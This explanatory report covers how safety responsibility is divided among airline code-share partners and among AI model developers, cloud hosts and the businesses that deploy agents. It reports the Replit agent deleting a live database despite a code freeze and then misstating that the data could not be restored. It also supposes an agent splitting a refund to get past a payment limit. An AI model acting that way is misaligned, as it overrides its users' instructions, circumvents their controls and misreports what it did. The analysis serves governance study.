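The department and the FAA issued the first guidelines on 29 February 2000, as an FAA document records. The Department of Transportation (2006) set out the process in more detail in its first revision:

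1. The American airline writes an audit programme, and the FAA accepts it or returns it with reasons.
2. The airline's auditors, or a firm it hires, visit the partner. They compare its operations with the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations body, on crew licensing, aircraft operation, airworthiness and dangerous goods.
3. Whenever the partner fails to meet a standard, the auditors record a *finding* and tell the partner within 24 hours.
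4. The partner corrects the problems. After a first audit, it has 12 months to do so.
5. The American airline's director of safety signs a *compliance statement*, affirming that the audit followed the accepted programme and that the partner meets the ICAO standards.
6. The FAA reviews the audit report, compares it with other information it holds and advises the department, which decides whether to allow the code-share.

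An audit is valid for 24 months from the closing meeting, where the auditors present their results to the partner. The American airline cannot put its code on the partner's flights until the partner has corrected its faults, so a partner that takes ten months to do this gets only 14 months of code-sharing out of its first audit. To renew, the airline has to start the next audit early enough for the partner to fix any problems before the old one expires.

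The airline must also monitor the partner between audits. The guidelines list accident rates, finances, strikes, the age of the fleet and the turnover of key staff, any of which might show that standards are slipping before an accident does. If the airline suspends the partnership for any reason, it must notify the FAA in writing.

The FAA rates foreign aviation authorities as Category 1 if they meet ICAO standards for supervising their airlines and Category 2 if they do not. An airline under a Category 2 authority normally cannot carry a U.S. airline's code, however well it does in its own audit. The only exception is for flights on aircraft that it leases, with crews, from an approved operator.

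The version now in force is Revision 6, dated 22 December 2015, according to the FAA's *Foreign Operator Lists*. In 2019 the FAA cancelled *Code-Share Safety Program* (2001), the order that had governed its own part in the scheme, and referred to its inspectors' handbook instead. The scheme continues. A page of that handbook (FAA, 2025) requires foreign airlines that carry an American code to meet the audit programme's requirements, even if they fly wholly outside the United States.

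### What GAO found in the audits

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the scheme's first years, before the 2006 revision. By then, the eight American airlines involved had 85 foreign partners. For *Aviation Safety* (2005), GAO drew a random sample of 149 audit reports from those the FAA had reviewed between February 2000 and September 2004, and estimated from it that the audits had produced 2,047 findings in all.

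Flight operations and maintenance had the most audit findings. Some foreign airlines, for example, had no policy on drug and alcohol testing or did not calibrate their tools properly. Airline officials told GAO that most findings were about missing paperwork, but GAO estimated that 23% involved deficient policies or procedures.

GAO was less satisfied with the follow-up on audit findings. It looked for a record of what the partner had done about each finding, who had accepted the correction and when. For an estimated 68% of findings, or roughly 1,400, the records were too incomplete to show that anyone had resolved the problem. The partners may well have fixed many of these problems, but outsiders could not tell which, even though the American airlines had signed compliance statements for all the audits.

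The FAA could not easily tell whether a partner airline had corrected the problems found in an audit. Its staff spent two to four hours on each report, normally made only spot checks on the corrections, and otherwise treated the compliance statement as proof. In one case the FAA raised no objection to a foreign airline even though its American partner said the airline had not finished its corrections. That audit had produced dozens of findings, and auditors found many of the same problems again two years later.

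Under the guidelines, airlines were supposed to sign only after every correction was complete. In practice, the FAA let them postpone correcting findings that were not "safety-critical", a term it had never defined. An airline could therefore classify a serious problem as minor and still submit its statement.

About a quarter of the audits reported no findings, which an FAA official considered questionable given how many standards an airline has to meet. One U.S. airline had used a contractor for 31 of the sampled audits, and more than half of those had no findings. The contractor explained that airlines prepare for audits and sometimes fix problems on the spot. If so, a clean report can omit faults the auditor saw. The FAA raised its concern with the airline but still accepted the contractor's audits.

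Airlines also had a conflict of interest, because they were auditing companies that brought them revenue. They told GAO that their safety and marketing departments were separate, and some safety officials said they did not know the financial terms of the partnerships. FAA officials were not worried, because they expected airlines to audit carefully to limit their own liability. Liability is a reasonable motive for auditing well, but it gives an airline little reason to keep records that could show it knew about an unresolved problem.

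The scheme had some effect. Over one 12-month period the FAA sent 18 of 50 audit reports back to the American airlines for further action. FAA officials said some airlines had dropped prospective partners after audits raised too many concerns. One airline official said foreign carriers had rewritten manuals and restructured programmes to qualify. The American airlines knew of no fatal accident on their foreign code-share routes in the about five and a half years since the scheme began, but fatal crashes are so rare that this is weak evidence that the audits prevented any.

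The department responded to most of the criticisms. The 2006 guidelines require auditors to record findings even if the partner corrects them during the visit, and repeat that the compliance statement must wait until every correction is complete. GAO later recorded that the FAA had required the programme's manager to be a trained safety inspector and had changed its review form to show whether all findings were closed. These changes address the gaps in the records, though the FAA still reviews the airline's report rather than inspecting the partner.

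Airlines were meanwhile moving to a shared audit, the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA), run by the airlines' trade body, the International Air Transport Association. Several airlines can use the same IOSA report on a partner, which saves much work because six of the eight American airlines had 18 foreign partners in common. IOSA also requires a record of how each finding was closed, unless it was corrected during the visit. One airline preferred to keep doing its own audits so that its staff could see a partner's operations in person.

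### Colgan Air and domestic partners

On the night of 12 February 2009, a turboprop flying from Newark to Buffalo crashed into a house, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. Continental Airlines had sold the flight under the name Continental Connection, but Colgan Air, a regional airline with its own FAA certificate, operated it.

The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the captain responded to a warning that the aircraft was about to stall by pulling the nose up, when he should have lowered it. It also faulted the crew for not watching their airspeed and for chatting during the approach, the captain for managing the flight badly, and Colgan for inadequate procedures on choosing and managing airspeed in icing conditions.

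The two airlines also trained their pilots differently. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Growth of Domestic Airline Code Sharing Warrants Increased Attention* (2013) reports that the NTSB found Colgan's training in teamwork between pilots less robust than Continental's. Colgan added parts of Continental's programme after the crash. Continental, whose name was on the ticket, already had the better training before the crash, but no rule required it to share that training with Colgan.

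In October 2010 the NTSB held a two-day symposium on code-sharing in Washington, which considered how far large airlines should oversee their regional partners. The answers reported by the Flight Safety Foundation (2010), a non-profit organisation, varied a good deal. The president of the regional airlines' association said it was unfair to imply, without evidence, that any carrier would cut costs at the expense of safety. A vice president of US Airways said his company was not "hands-on" in its partners' training but offered expertise.

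Some large airlines were asking their regional partners for more. A growing number of regional carriers went through the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA) every two years and shared the reports with the airlines that sold their seats. American Eagle was the only one of American Airlines' partners not yet on the IOSA registry. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, an American Eagle executive said the airline had thought registration unnecessary until news stories began to question the safety of regional airlines.

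The NTSB also asked whether a private audit scheme could keep safety problems from the government, because only current or prospective partners might see the results. In a second article, the Flight Safety Foundation (2010) quoted an IATA adviser's reply that IOSA was "never meant to be 'pseudo-regulatory'". That describes the scheme's purpose but does not remove the concern. If two airlines learn from an audit that a third has a serious weakness, its other passengers benefit only if somebody tells the regulator or makes the airline fix it.

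That August, Congress had already passed the Airline Safety and Federal Aviation Administration Extension Act of 2010. The act required co-pilots to hold the same class of licence as captains, which normally takes 1,500 hours of flying, and ordered new rules on rest and stall training. It also required ticket websites to name the operating carrier on the first page of search results. Both Colgan pilots already had more than 1,500 hours, so the new licence requirement, the best-known of these changes, would not by itself have kept either from flying. The act raised the standard for all airlines but did not require large airlines to audit their regional partners.

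The FAA told the DOT Office of Inspector General that large and regional airlines meet the same regulations, and that any airline that complies is safe enough, whether or not it code-shares. The argument has some force, because a regulator's direct inspection is a stronger safeguard than a business partner's audit. But Colgan held an FAA certificate, and its training was still weaker than Continental's. Regulations set a minimum, and passengers who buy a ticket from a large airline may reasonably expect that airline's own standard.

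The auditors were also concerned about what the agreements paid for. They obtained 13 contracts between large and regional airlines, and 12 of them rewarded punctuality. Some paid the regional airline only if it completed a set share of its flights, such as 95%. A manager deciding whether to delay a flight for a repair might have a financial reason not to. The auditors found no accident caused by such terms, but nobody at the FAA was reading the contracts to look for the risk. The auditors recommended that the FAA start doing so. The FAA only partly agreed, replying that it already watched other warning signs, such as mergers. The auditors closed the recommendation in April 2016, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's list of recommendations.

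Passengers can do little to protect themselves if they do not know which airline is operating their flight. When the auditors telephoned 16 travel agents about code-shared flights, 14 failed to identify the operating carrier properly, even when asked directly. The department countered that only three of the 55,181 complaints it had received in five years concerned code-share disclosure. That figure offers little reassurance, because passengers who never learn that another airline flew the aircraft would not know to complain.

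### Claiming against either airline

The Montreal Convention, a 1999 treaty that covers most international flights, lets an injured passenger claim without working out which airline was at fault. Article 39 distinguishes the *contracting carrier*, which made the contract with the passenger, from the *actual carrier*, which flies all or part of the journey with the contracting carrier's authority. On a code-shared flight, these are usually the marketing carrier and the operating carrier, respectively.

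Under Article 40, the contracting carrier is liable for the whole journey and the actual carrier only for the part it flies. Under Article 41, for that part, each airline is also liable for what the other did or failed to do. However, the contracting carrier's conduct cannot make the actual carrier liable for more than the treaty's ordinary limits.

Suppose an American airline sells a passenger a journey from Chicago to Nairobi. It flies the first leg, to Frankfurt, and a partner flies the second. If a mistake by the partner's crew injures the passenger, the passenger can claim against either airline or both, but cannot recover the same loss twice. Whichever airline pays can try to recover the money from the other under their agreement, because Article 48 preserves their rights against each other. If the injury had happened on the way to Frankfurt, only the American airline would be liable.

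The treaty also makes fault largely irrelevant to smaller claims. An airline is liable for death or bodily injury in an accident up to a threshold, roughly $200,000 since the end of 2024, and can use proof that it took care as a defense only above that amount. An airline that sells a seat on a partner's aircraft thus takes on much of the partner's risk, which gives it a financial reason to check the partner first.

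The rule protects only passengers on international journeys. In the Colgan crash, it might have covered a traveller connecting to Buffalo after arriving in Newark from abroad, but it did not cover passengers on purely domestic tickets or the man who died in the house the plane hit.

### What carries over to robotaxis and AI agents

The simplest arrangement to copy is the one from 2000. The FAA could not inspect every foreign airline, so it made access to American customers depend on an audit by the company that wanted to sell the seats. A city or state that lacks the staff to examine robotaxi companies could require the ride-hailing app to audit them. It would matter who signs. A marketing carrier's director of safety signs for the partner's compliance, whereas Uber asks its partners to certify their own competence.

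Platforms could also easily adopt GAO's test for a closed finding, because it costs almost nothing. If a platform's auditor finds that a depot has been skipping camera calibration, the record should show what the depot changed, who accepted the change and when. Auditors who never find anything should also draw scrutiny, as should contracts that pay a fleet for completed trips but not for taking a possibly unsafe car out of service.

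Airlines' audits of their code-share partners work as well as they do because a regulator has certified each partner, the FAA has rated that regulator, and the auditors work from a common set of ICAO standards. Uber has no comparable standard for its partners' safety plans, so two careful auditors could examine the same robotaxi company and disagree about whether it passed. Making platforms audit their partners before a common standard exists would add paperwork without necessarily making the cars safer.

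The 24-month audit cycle would not suit software. An airline's training and maintenance change slowly enough for a two-year-old audit to remain useful, although one airline official described an audit to GAO as a snapshot. A robotaxi's driving can change with every update, so an audit would have to concentrate on how the vendor tests and releases its software, with a fresh check after any major change. It would also need people who can judge the evidence. GAO found FAA inspectors reviewing IOSA-based audits without IOSA training, and driving software would be harder for them to assess than a maintenance manual.

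Incident data would also be a weaker check on robotaxi fleets and AI agents than on airlines. Airlines have counted destroyed aircraft per million flights for decades. In 2004 the rate was 0.29 in North America and 5.32 in the Middle East. Delta could compare its partner's record with its own over nine years, but most robotaxi fleets are too new for such a comparison. For AI agents, there isn't yet an agreed unit to count, since a mistaken refund and a deleted customer database are both single errors.

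AI agents also differ in how much power the deploying business has over its supplier. Delta was a customer large enough to send auditors abroad and to walk away from a partner. An online shop that deploys an agent sells to the public, as Delta did, but has no such power over a model developer with thousands of other customers. A shared audit like IOSA, in which one assessor examines the developer and many businesses read the report, would suit the shop better. The shop would learn something about the model from the report, but not whether its own refund limit was sensible. The NTSB's question about IOSA would also apply, unless the assessor had to report serious problems to a public authority.

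The Montreal rule depends much less on standards or data. A legislature could let an injured robotaxi rider claim against either the app or the fleet company and leave the two to settle the cost between themselves. It would need to go further than the treaty, though, because robotaxis share the road with cyclists and pedestrians who are not passengers.

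## Supplying an AI model through an API or cloud host

Delta could visit a foreign airline before selling seats on that airline's flights, whereas a small business that rents an AI model usually just accepts standard terms on a web page. Those terms are at least public, because model developers and cloud hosts sell to so many customers at once. Uber and Lucid redacted much of their agreement.

### The path of one request

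When a customer of the furniture shop in the first section complains about a broken table, the message reaches the shop's application first. The shop can see everything at this point, including the customer's past orders and its instructions to the agent. It can filter the message, for instance by removing a card number the customer typed, and it decides what to log.

The application then sends everything the model needs to the cloud host. Suppose the host is Amazon Bedrock, the service through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out models from many developers. Bedrock checks for abuse and offers filters that the shop can configure to block certain topics or redact personal details. But AWS tells customers on its security blog that they must turn on logging for their applications, so a shop that never did may be unable to get a transcript from the host.

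Next, the model processes the request. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) describes such exchanges as stateless, meaning the model has no memory of earlier ones. The application must therefore resend the relevant history at every step, so whoever processes a late request can see most of the task. Whether the model developer can see it depends on how the shop bought access. The developer may also filter the output. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in its *Usage Policy* that real-time safeguards may block or limit some answers.

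If the output is a request for the $180 refund, the shop has one last chance to stop the payment. Burgess stresses that the application can reject any output. Ordinary code can enforce the refund limit, check the order number and count the customer's previous refunds.

Companies that provide outside tools see much less. The payment company receives a request to refund $180 to a card. It can refuse, and it keeps a record of the transaction, but it doesn't see the complaint or the shop's instructions. Anthropic's browser and command-line tools run in the customer's own environment, according to its *API and data retention*. Anthropic may therefore see the command and whatever result the application sends back, but not what else changed on the customer's computers. If an agent fetches a web page, the site's publisher may log the visit under its own policy.

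Investigating a mistaken refund would require the conversation, the tool request and the payment record. Only the shop handles all three, so its log matters most.

### Buying directly or through a cloud host

The same Claude model is available through at least six routes. The *data processor* in the table is the company that handles the content on the customer's behalf. The last column covers Claude Fable 5 and its successors, for which Anthropic requires 30 days' retention.

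| Route | Data processor | The 30-day record |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic holds it |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic holds it |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | Stays with AWS |
| Google Cloud, managed by Anthropic | Anthropic | Same policy as buying directly |
| Google Cloud, managed by Google | Google | Stays with Google |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Customer enables it for each Azure subscription |

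AWS and Google each offer two routes with different data processors, so the cloud host's name alone doesn't show who can see the content. Microsoft's customers have found the division of roles confusing. In *Clarification Need*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, Meyer (2026) noted that Microsoft handled identity and billing while Anthropic processed the prompts, and asked which company's terms governed data retention.

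A customer who buys directly can arrange *zero data retention*, under which Anthropic stores no prompts or answers after returning a response. However, if its automated systems flag a conversation, Anthropic may keep the content for up to two years. Zero retention is also normally unavailable for Covered Models, Anthropic's term for models whose capabilities it considers especially risky if misused. Anthropic's *Covered Models* document applies the 30-day rule to these models on every platform.

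Anthropic wants this record because some attacks are visible only across many requests. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. A filter that examines one request at a time could miss the pattern.

Review of Fable 5 content on Bedrock has moved from Anthropic to AWS since the model launched in June 2026. At launch, customers had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic for retention and possible human review, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). For earlier models, this content had stayed with AWS. By November, AWS had stopped offering this kind of sharing. Its *Data retention* documentation says that AWS keeps Fable content for up to 30 days and that its own staff may review it, because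 Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access.

Anthropic therefore requires AWS to run a safety check on content that Anthropic does not receive. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, automated systems examine all retained Fable traffic, and staff may review what those systems flag. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS retains only flagged traffic. Neither AWS page describes a way to warn the developer about a pattern of misuse without sharing the content. An attacker who split requests between Bedrock, Google's cloud and Anthropic's own API could leave each company with only part of the pattern.

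For many other models, the host keeps nothing. Claude Opus 4.8 supports zero retention on Bedrock, and AWS does not keep its conversations even if the customer selects a more permissive retention setting. If the furniture shop used Opus 4.8 on Bedrock and kept no log of its own, there would normally be no record of the conversation that led to a mistaken refund.

Many customers want to keep their records away from the model developer, and a hospital or law firm may have good reason, sometimes a legal duty, to do so. Anthropic plans a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would combine automated monitoring with the option of storing retained data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. Until then, some eligible customers can use Fable models with zero data retention, though AWS says this will end on Bedrock after 31 December 2026. The compromise would protect confidentiality,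 but investigators might depend on the customer they suspect for evidence.

### What the customer agrees to

The standard terms assign most of the responsibility for an agent to the business that deploys it. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as published in November 2026, with OpenAI's May 2025 Services Agreement. OpenAI has since reissued its agreement, effective 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. The OpenAI column therefore shows the company's general approach and may not match its current contract.

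| Subject | Anthropic, November 2026 | OpenAI, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's responsibility | All activity under its account; judging whether outputs suit its use | All activity under its account; all use of outputs, and judging their accuracy and suitability |
| Promise about quality | None; the service comes "as is" | The service will materially match its documentation; otherwise "as is" |
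| Claims the developer covers | Infringement of intellectual property | Infringement of intellectual property |
| Claims the customer covers | Those related to its inputs or to prohibited uses | Those related to its content, its own applications or use in breach of the agreement |
| Limit on most other liability | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months |

Suppose the furniture shop pays Anthropic $500 a month and loses $200,000 in sales and rebuilding costs when its agent deletes the order database. The cap would limit a claim against Anthropic to $6,000, the last year's fees. The shop could struggle to recover even that, because the terms exclude lost profits and lost data, and it would have to show that Anthropic had broken a promise or a legal duty. The limits also apply to negligence and product liability, as far as the law allows.

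The developers' indemnities would not help, because they cover intellectual property claims. If an artist sued the shop over an image that the model produced, Anthropic might have to defend the shop, but it makes no similar promise for a wrong refund, a deleted file or an injury. Even the intellectual property indemnity excludes claims that arise from combining the model with other companies' technology, and an agent always involves such a combination.

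The customer's promise to the developer can be much broader. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, the customer covers third-party claims related to its application. If a stranger harmed by an agent sued OpenAI, the business running the agent might have to pay OpenAI's damages and legal fees even if the model was at fault. Anthropic's version appears narrower, but every request contains an input, so many claims could count as "related to" inputs.

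Customers who buy a model through a cloud host keep their duties. AWS makes Bedrock customers responsible for what they and their users put into a model and for the content it generates. Anthropic's Usage Policy also applies to people who use Claude through a cloud host. Anyone who deploys an agent must ensure that it complies with the policy, including when it acts through tools or connected systems.

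OpenAI updated its *Service terms* (2026) on 13 November with a section on agentic features, which makes users responsible for the actions these features take on their behalf. Users must provide oversight suited to the task, including setting limits and reviewing actions. For a shop that uses an agent to handle returns, a spending limit would be an obvious first step. But the shop still would not know from the limit or the review how often the model will misread a complaint.

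### Uses that need a person

Anthropic's current policy requires human review when a model's recommendation could seriously affect someone's life. The requirement covers legal, medical and financial advice, and decisions on matters such as credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and public benefits. A qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must review it before anyone delivers it as advice or acts on it. The person affected must also be told that AI produced it.

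As an exception, an insurer can use a model to approve and pay a claim in full without human review where the law permits, but a partial payment needs a reviewer. A shop's agent can issue an ordinary furniture refund alone because such refunds are not on the list, but it must disclose that it is an AI.

The policy has separate rules for physical equipment. If a model steers a vehicle among people without human approval of each action, a qualified person must be able to watch the vehicle and stop it at any time. The vehicle must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's service. Limits such as maximum speed must work independently of the model's output. An engineer can test whether a speed limiter works, which makes this requirement more practical than asking an operator to "use the model safely".

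In August 2025 Anthropic said that its high-risk requirements applied only to consumer-facing outputs, not to dealings between businesses. Under its current policy, whether they apply depends on how a model's recommendation affects an individual, so they also cover an employer that uses a model internally to rank job applicants. An earlier version of OpenAI's usage policies, recorded by ConductAtlas, prohibited automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas including employment, housing, medicine and critical infrastructure.

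A developer would struggle to enforce a human-review rule even with full access to the prompts. If the model recommends rejecting a job applicant, the API record shows the recommendation but not whether a manager then spent ten minutes on the application or clicked "approve" without reading it. The operator has to keep evidence of the manager's review.

### When the developer changes the model

An operator tests an agent with a particular model, instructions and tools. Suppose the furniture shop tries its agent on 500 varied refund requests and finds no wrong refunds. If the tests resemble real requests, the shop can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 0.6%, because an agent with that error rate would have only about a 5% chance of passing all 500 tests (0.994^500 ≈ 0.05). At 20,000 requests a year, that still allows up to 120 wrong refunds.

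If the developer replaces the model, the shop no longer has grounds for even this modest confidence. The new model may be better on average and still fail on cases the old one handled well. The shop has to rerun the 500 tests, which takes fairly little work, and then consider whether they are still the right tests.

For example, the shop's software might reject any single refund above $200. The old model passed the case to staff after a rejection. The new one, which is better at finding ways to complete a task, splits a $300 refund into two payments of $150, and both pass the check. The old tests would miss this if they checked only whether each payment was below the limit.

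Operators of the most capable models often have to consider version changes. Anthropic designated Fable 5 as a Covered Model on 9 June 2026, Fable 5.1 on 31 August and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so a business that adopted each version would have had two changes to test in five months. All three were still available in November, so an operator can keep the old version while it tests the new one, but only until the developer retires the old one.

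The terms give operators little control over model changes or loss of access. OpenAI's 2025 agreement allowed it to update its services and required it to notify customers if an update materially reduced functionality. The customer had five business days after that to decide whether to leave, which may be too little time for proper testing. A new model that can do more but behaves differently might not require notice. Anthropic can end its agreement with a customer for any reason on 30 days' notice, and it can suspend access sooner in some cases.

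Neither agreement gives the customer a right to approve a new model. Uber's contract with Lucid at least has a schedule for validating updates, although Lucid left it blank in the public copy. A large customer may be able to negotiate a similar schedule with a model developer.

Changes at the host can also break an agent. On Bedrock, a request to a Fable model fails if the customer's data-retention setting is too strict for that model. An administrator who tightened the setting for privacy reasons could cut off a working agent, perhaps after it had cancelled an order but before it had issued the refund. Operators should therefore test what happens when the model stops responding, as well as when it gives bad answers.

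### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out an AI agent from Replit, whose service lets people build software by describing what they want. He posted publicly about the project as he worked. On about the ninth day, the agent deleted the project's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

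Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent not to make changes without permission. The agent ran the destructive command anyway. Its output then stated that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried Replit's rollback function and recovered the database.

Lemkin controlled the instructions and chose to put real business records into an experimental project. Replit ran the agent and hosted the database, so it was both operator and platform. It decided which commands the agent could execute, whether development work could touch live data, and how backups worked. Replit built its agent on models from outside developers, including Anthropic. A model's developer has the most influence over how reliably the model follows an instruction to stop.

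Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly accepted responsibility on the company's behalf. He called the deletion unacceptable, said it should never have been possible, and offered Lemkin a refund. Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones and promised a mode in which users could plan changes with the agent without letting it alter their code.

None of these measures required a new model. If the agent had not had access to the live database, its failure to follow the freeze would have been only an annoyance. The case is therefore good evidence that operators should be responsible for limiting an agent's permissions. It also shows that written instructions are a weak safety control, since Lemkin's freeze was a sentence in a conversation that Replit's software did not enforce.

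Establishing why the model produced the command is much harder. The agent's output included an apology that attributed the deletion to panic, which many news reports repeated. But *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) warns that a language model's explanation of its reasoning can be plausible without being true. Replit could examine the logs and change the agent's permissions, but it couldn't determine the cause by asking the agent.

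### How much the operator should carry

Burgess makes a general argument for holding the operator responsible, based on Promise Theory, a way of analysing systems whose parts make their own decisions. Its basic rule is that no part can make a promise on behalf of another. A supplier can offer a service, but whoever receives it decides whether to rely on it. Burgess concludes that responsibility accumulates downstream, with the party that accepts an output and acts on it. The owner of an agent is ultimately responsible for it, though the end user is also responsible for choosing to use the service.

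There are also practical reasons to make the operator responsible. The furniture shop knows what a normal refund looks like and which customers have complained before. It can set a limit, require approval or decide not to use an agent at all. The model developer serves businesses in every industry and cannot set a sensible refund limit for each. Being responsible also discourages the operator from giving an agent more access than the task needs.

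The main objection is that an operator can refuse a bad output only if it can recognise it. Reed and colleagues argue that no company in the supply chain has all the relevant information. The developer knows the model's limitations but not how customers will use it, while the business using the agent knows the task but may not know those limitations. Suppliers may keep what they know confidential or may not have noticed a risk. Some risks come from combining several companies' technology and appear only in use.

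Burgess suggests that a dissatisfied customer can switch suppliers. This would help if a model were unavailable or obviously poor. It helps less with a rare, hidden fault, because the customer may not discover the fault until it has caused damage, and the replacement may have its own faults that need new tests. Burgess also accepts that an investigation of a complicated system may end in a compromise between several parties rather than blame for one.

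A fair division would give each company the duties it is able to carry out. An operator can keep backups, restrict permissions and cap payments without understanding the model's internal workings, so it should be fully responsible for those tasks. The operator cannot retrain the model or see failures reported by the developer's other customers, so the developer should have to test for dangerous behaviour, warn customers about known faults and give them enough notice to test a replacement model. The host should keep its filters and access controls working, and give warning when only it can see a problem.

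The standard terms fall short of this. They give the customer detailed oversight duties but promise it very little information about the model. Legislators can correct this imbalance where contracts do not. The EU has begun to do so by giving separate duties to the companies that provide AI systems and those that deploy them.

### Proposals for dividing the duties

Reed and colleagues propose that the regulated business, such as a bank that uses an agent, remain primarily responsible. Regulators would also assess each supplier's responsibility, based on how much it contributed to a risk, what it knew and what it could have done to prevent the risk. A bank could not excuse a bad decision by blaming the model, but a developer that had concealed a known fault would also be held responsible. Microsoft, a cloud host, funded the research, although the proposal would extend regulation to companies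 like it.

This approach is fair in principle but would be difficult to apply in advance. A company needs to know whether checking the agent's permissions is its job, but a test based on contribution and knowledge may not settle this until after an accident. Regulators would have to turn the test into specific duties.

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) address another boundary, between an agent and the website it uses. Suppose a traveller authorises an agent to log in to their airline account and book a flight. The traveller holds the account, another company provides the agent, and the airline's website is the platform. Zhang and Xu ask who should decide whether the agent may use the account.

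If the platform decides which agents can use its site, it can block unsafe software, but it can also block useful agents to protect its business. An agent's provider may expect this and invest too little in making the agent work well with the site. If the account holder decides, the provider has more reason to invest but may neglect risks to the platform or other people, such as fraud or leaked data.

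Zhang and Xu model the bargaining with the *Shapley value*, which gives each party its average contribution over every order in which the parties could join a project. In an invented example, the traveller, the agent's provider and the airline create $90 of value together. If the airline can block the agent, any smaller group creates nothing, and each party's share is $30. If the traveller and the provider could create $60 without the airline's consent, the airline would add value only when it joined last, which happens in a third of the possible orders, and it would then add $30. Its share would fall to $10, and the other two would receive $40 each. The traveller and the provider would therefore gain more from investing in the agent, but the calculation does not protect outsiders whom the agent might harm.

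Their solution is *certified delegation*. An agent would earn protected access by meeting requirements that someone can verify:

- the account holder has explicitly authorised it and can revoke that permission
- it keeps records that others can audit
- it respects limits on how often it sends requests
- it takes only the data it needs
- it meets standards for security and accountability

The platform could not refuse a certified agent just for being automated, but it could block one that lacked certification or broke the rules. Zhang and Xu support the idea with a mathematical model and simulations, which they present as illustrations rather than estimates of any real dispute.

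Certification would give each party a clearer job than today's terms do. The account holder would set the agent's authority, the agent's provider would prove that the agent stays within it, and the platform would check the certificate and watch for abuse. As with airline audits, the result would depend on a common standard and a competent assessor. This three-party division gives no separate role to a company that supplies the underlying AI model to the agent's provider. If that company changed the model after certification, somebody would have to decide whether the certificate was still valid.

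## Laws that name the responsible company in advance

When a flight has a safety problem, the aviation authority knows which company to call, because one airline holds the certificate for that flight. Legislators have begun to create similar roles for self-driving cars and AI systems. A *designated responsible company* is one that the law names, before any accident, as answerable to the regulator for a stated part of a system's safety. The law usually describes the role, and a register or permit shows which company fills it.

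A designated company has duties from the first day of service, whereas courts decide liability only after somebody has suffered harm. If a robotaxi fleet runs for a month with badly aligned cameras and hits nobody, there is no victim who could sue, but the regulator can still make the designated company fix the cars. Designation also does not settle who pays after a crash. In the UK, the car's insurer compensates the victim first and can then try to recover the money from the company at fault.

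### Three roles in the UK

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* divides up the responsibilities of an ordinary taxi driver. Ministers may authorise a self-driving vehicle only if it can drive in stated places and conditions to an acceptably safe standard, and with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law, while nobody watches the road ready to intervene. Every authorised vehicle must always have an *authorised self-driving entity*, the company responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet these requirements. A public register will list this company by name.

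The duty therefore lasts as long as the authorisation. Under the Lucid agreement, by contrast, it was unclear whether Lucid had to keep accepting Nuro's updates to its cars after the contract ended.

The second role is the *no-user-in-charge operator*. A user-in-charge is a person in the car who could take control but is not driving. When a journey has no such person, a licensed operator must oversee it and has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. The government guidance *Automated passenger service permits* (2026) adds maintenance to the operator's job. It also describes the likely self-driving entity as the ADS developer or the vehicle's manufacturer.

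A company that carries passengers can also get a permit from the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency in place of the usual taxi or private hire licence. The government expects to make this permit compulsory for driverless passenger services once the Act is fully in force. Its terms will probably focus on things such as passengers' safety from crime, access for disabled people and punctuality. For a taxi-like service in England, the local licensing authority must consent to the permit. If it does not answer within six weeks, it is treated as having consented. The Vehicle Certification Agency judges how well the car drives, so the licensing authority does not have to.

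One company may fill all three roles. The UK Parliament also made it an offence to withhold safety information from regulators or give them false safety information, and senior managers can be personally liable. A company could not pass that risk to a supplier by contract.

### A London ride with Wayve and Uber

On 3 September 2026, Uber began offering rides in London in electric Fords running software from Wayve, a British autonomy vendor. Transport for London, the city's transport authority, approved up to 15 cars for a one-year supervised trial (Nordqvist, 2026, *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*).

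The companies did not use the new permit. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that Transport for London licensed the cars as private hire vehicles. For now, a licensed driver must therefore sit behind the wheel and remain legally responsible for the whole journey, even though another company wrote the car's software. Wayve (2026) calls the rides autonomous, but they do not meet the Act's definition because a person is monitoring the road in order to intervene.

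If the companies removed the driver after the Act came fully into force, they would have to fill the three roles. The table gives a plausible division, based on what each company does now.

| Role | Plausible company | A problem it would have to deal with |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | Wayve, or possibly Ford | The cars repeatedly misread temporary traffic lights |
| No-user-in-charge operator | Wayve, Uber or a fleet company | A car stops in a bus lane with a passenger inside |
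| Permit holder | Uber, whose app riders use to book, unlock the car and start the trip | Blind passengers cannot find their cars |

Some problems would be the responsibility of two companies. Suppose a mechanic refits a camera slightly out of alignment. The operator is responsible for maintenance, but Wayve must ensure that the car still passes the self-driving test. Because the regulator could pursue either company, both have a reason to check the camera, but each could also assume that the other has done so.

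In the first section's invented cyclist case, no rule required the fleet company to tell the vendor about the skipped calibration. The Act lets ministers write such a rule. Regulations can require the self-driving entity and the operator to share information with private businesses as well as public authorities, provided the regulations specify the purpose.

### What is in force in Britain

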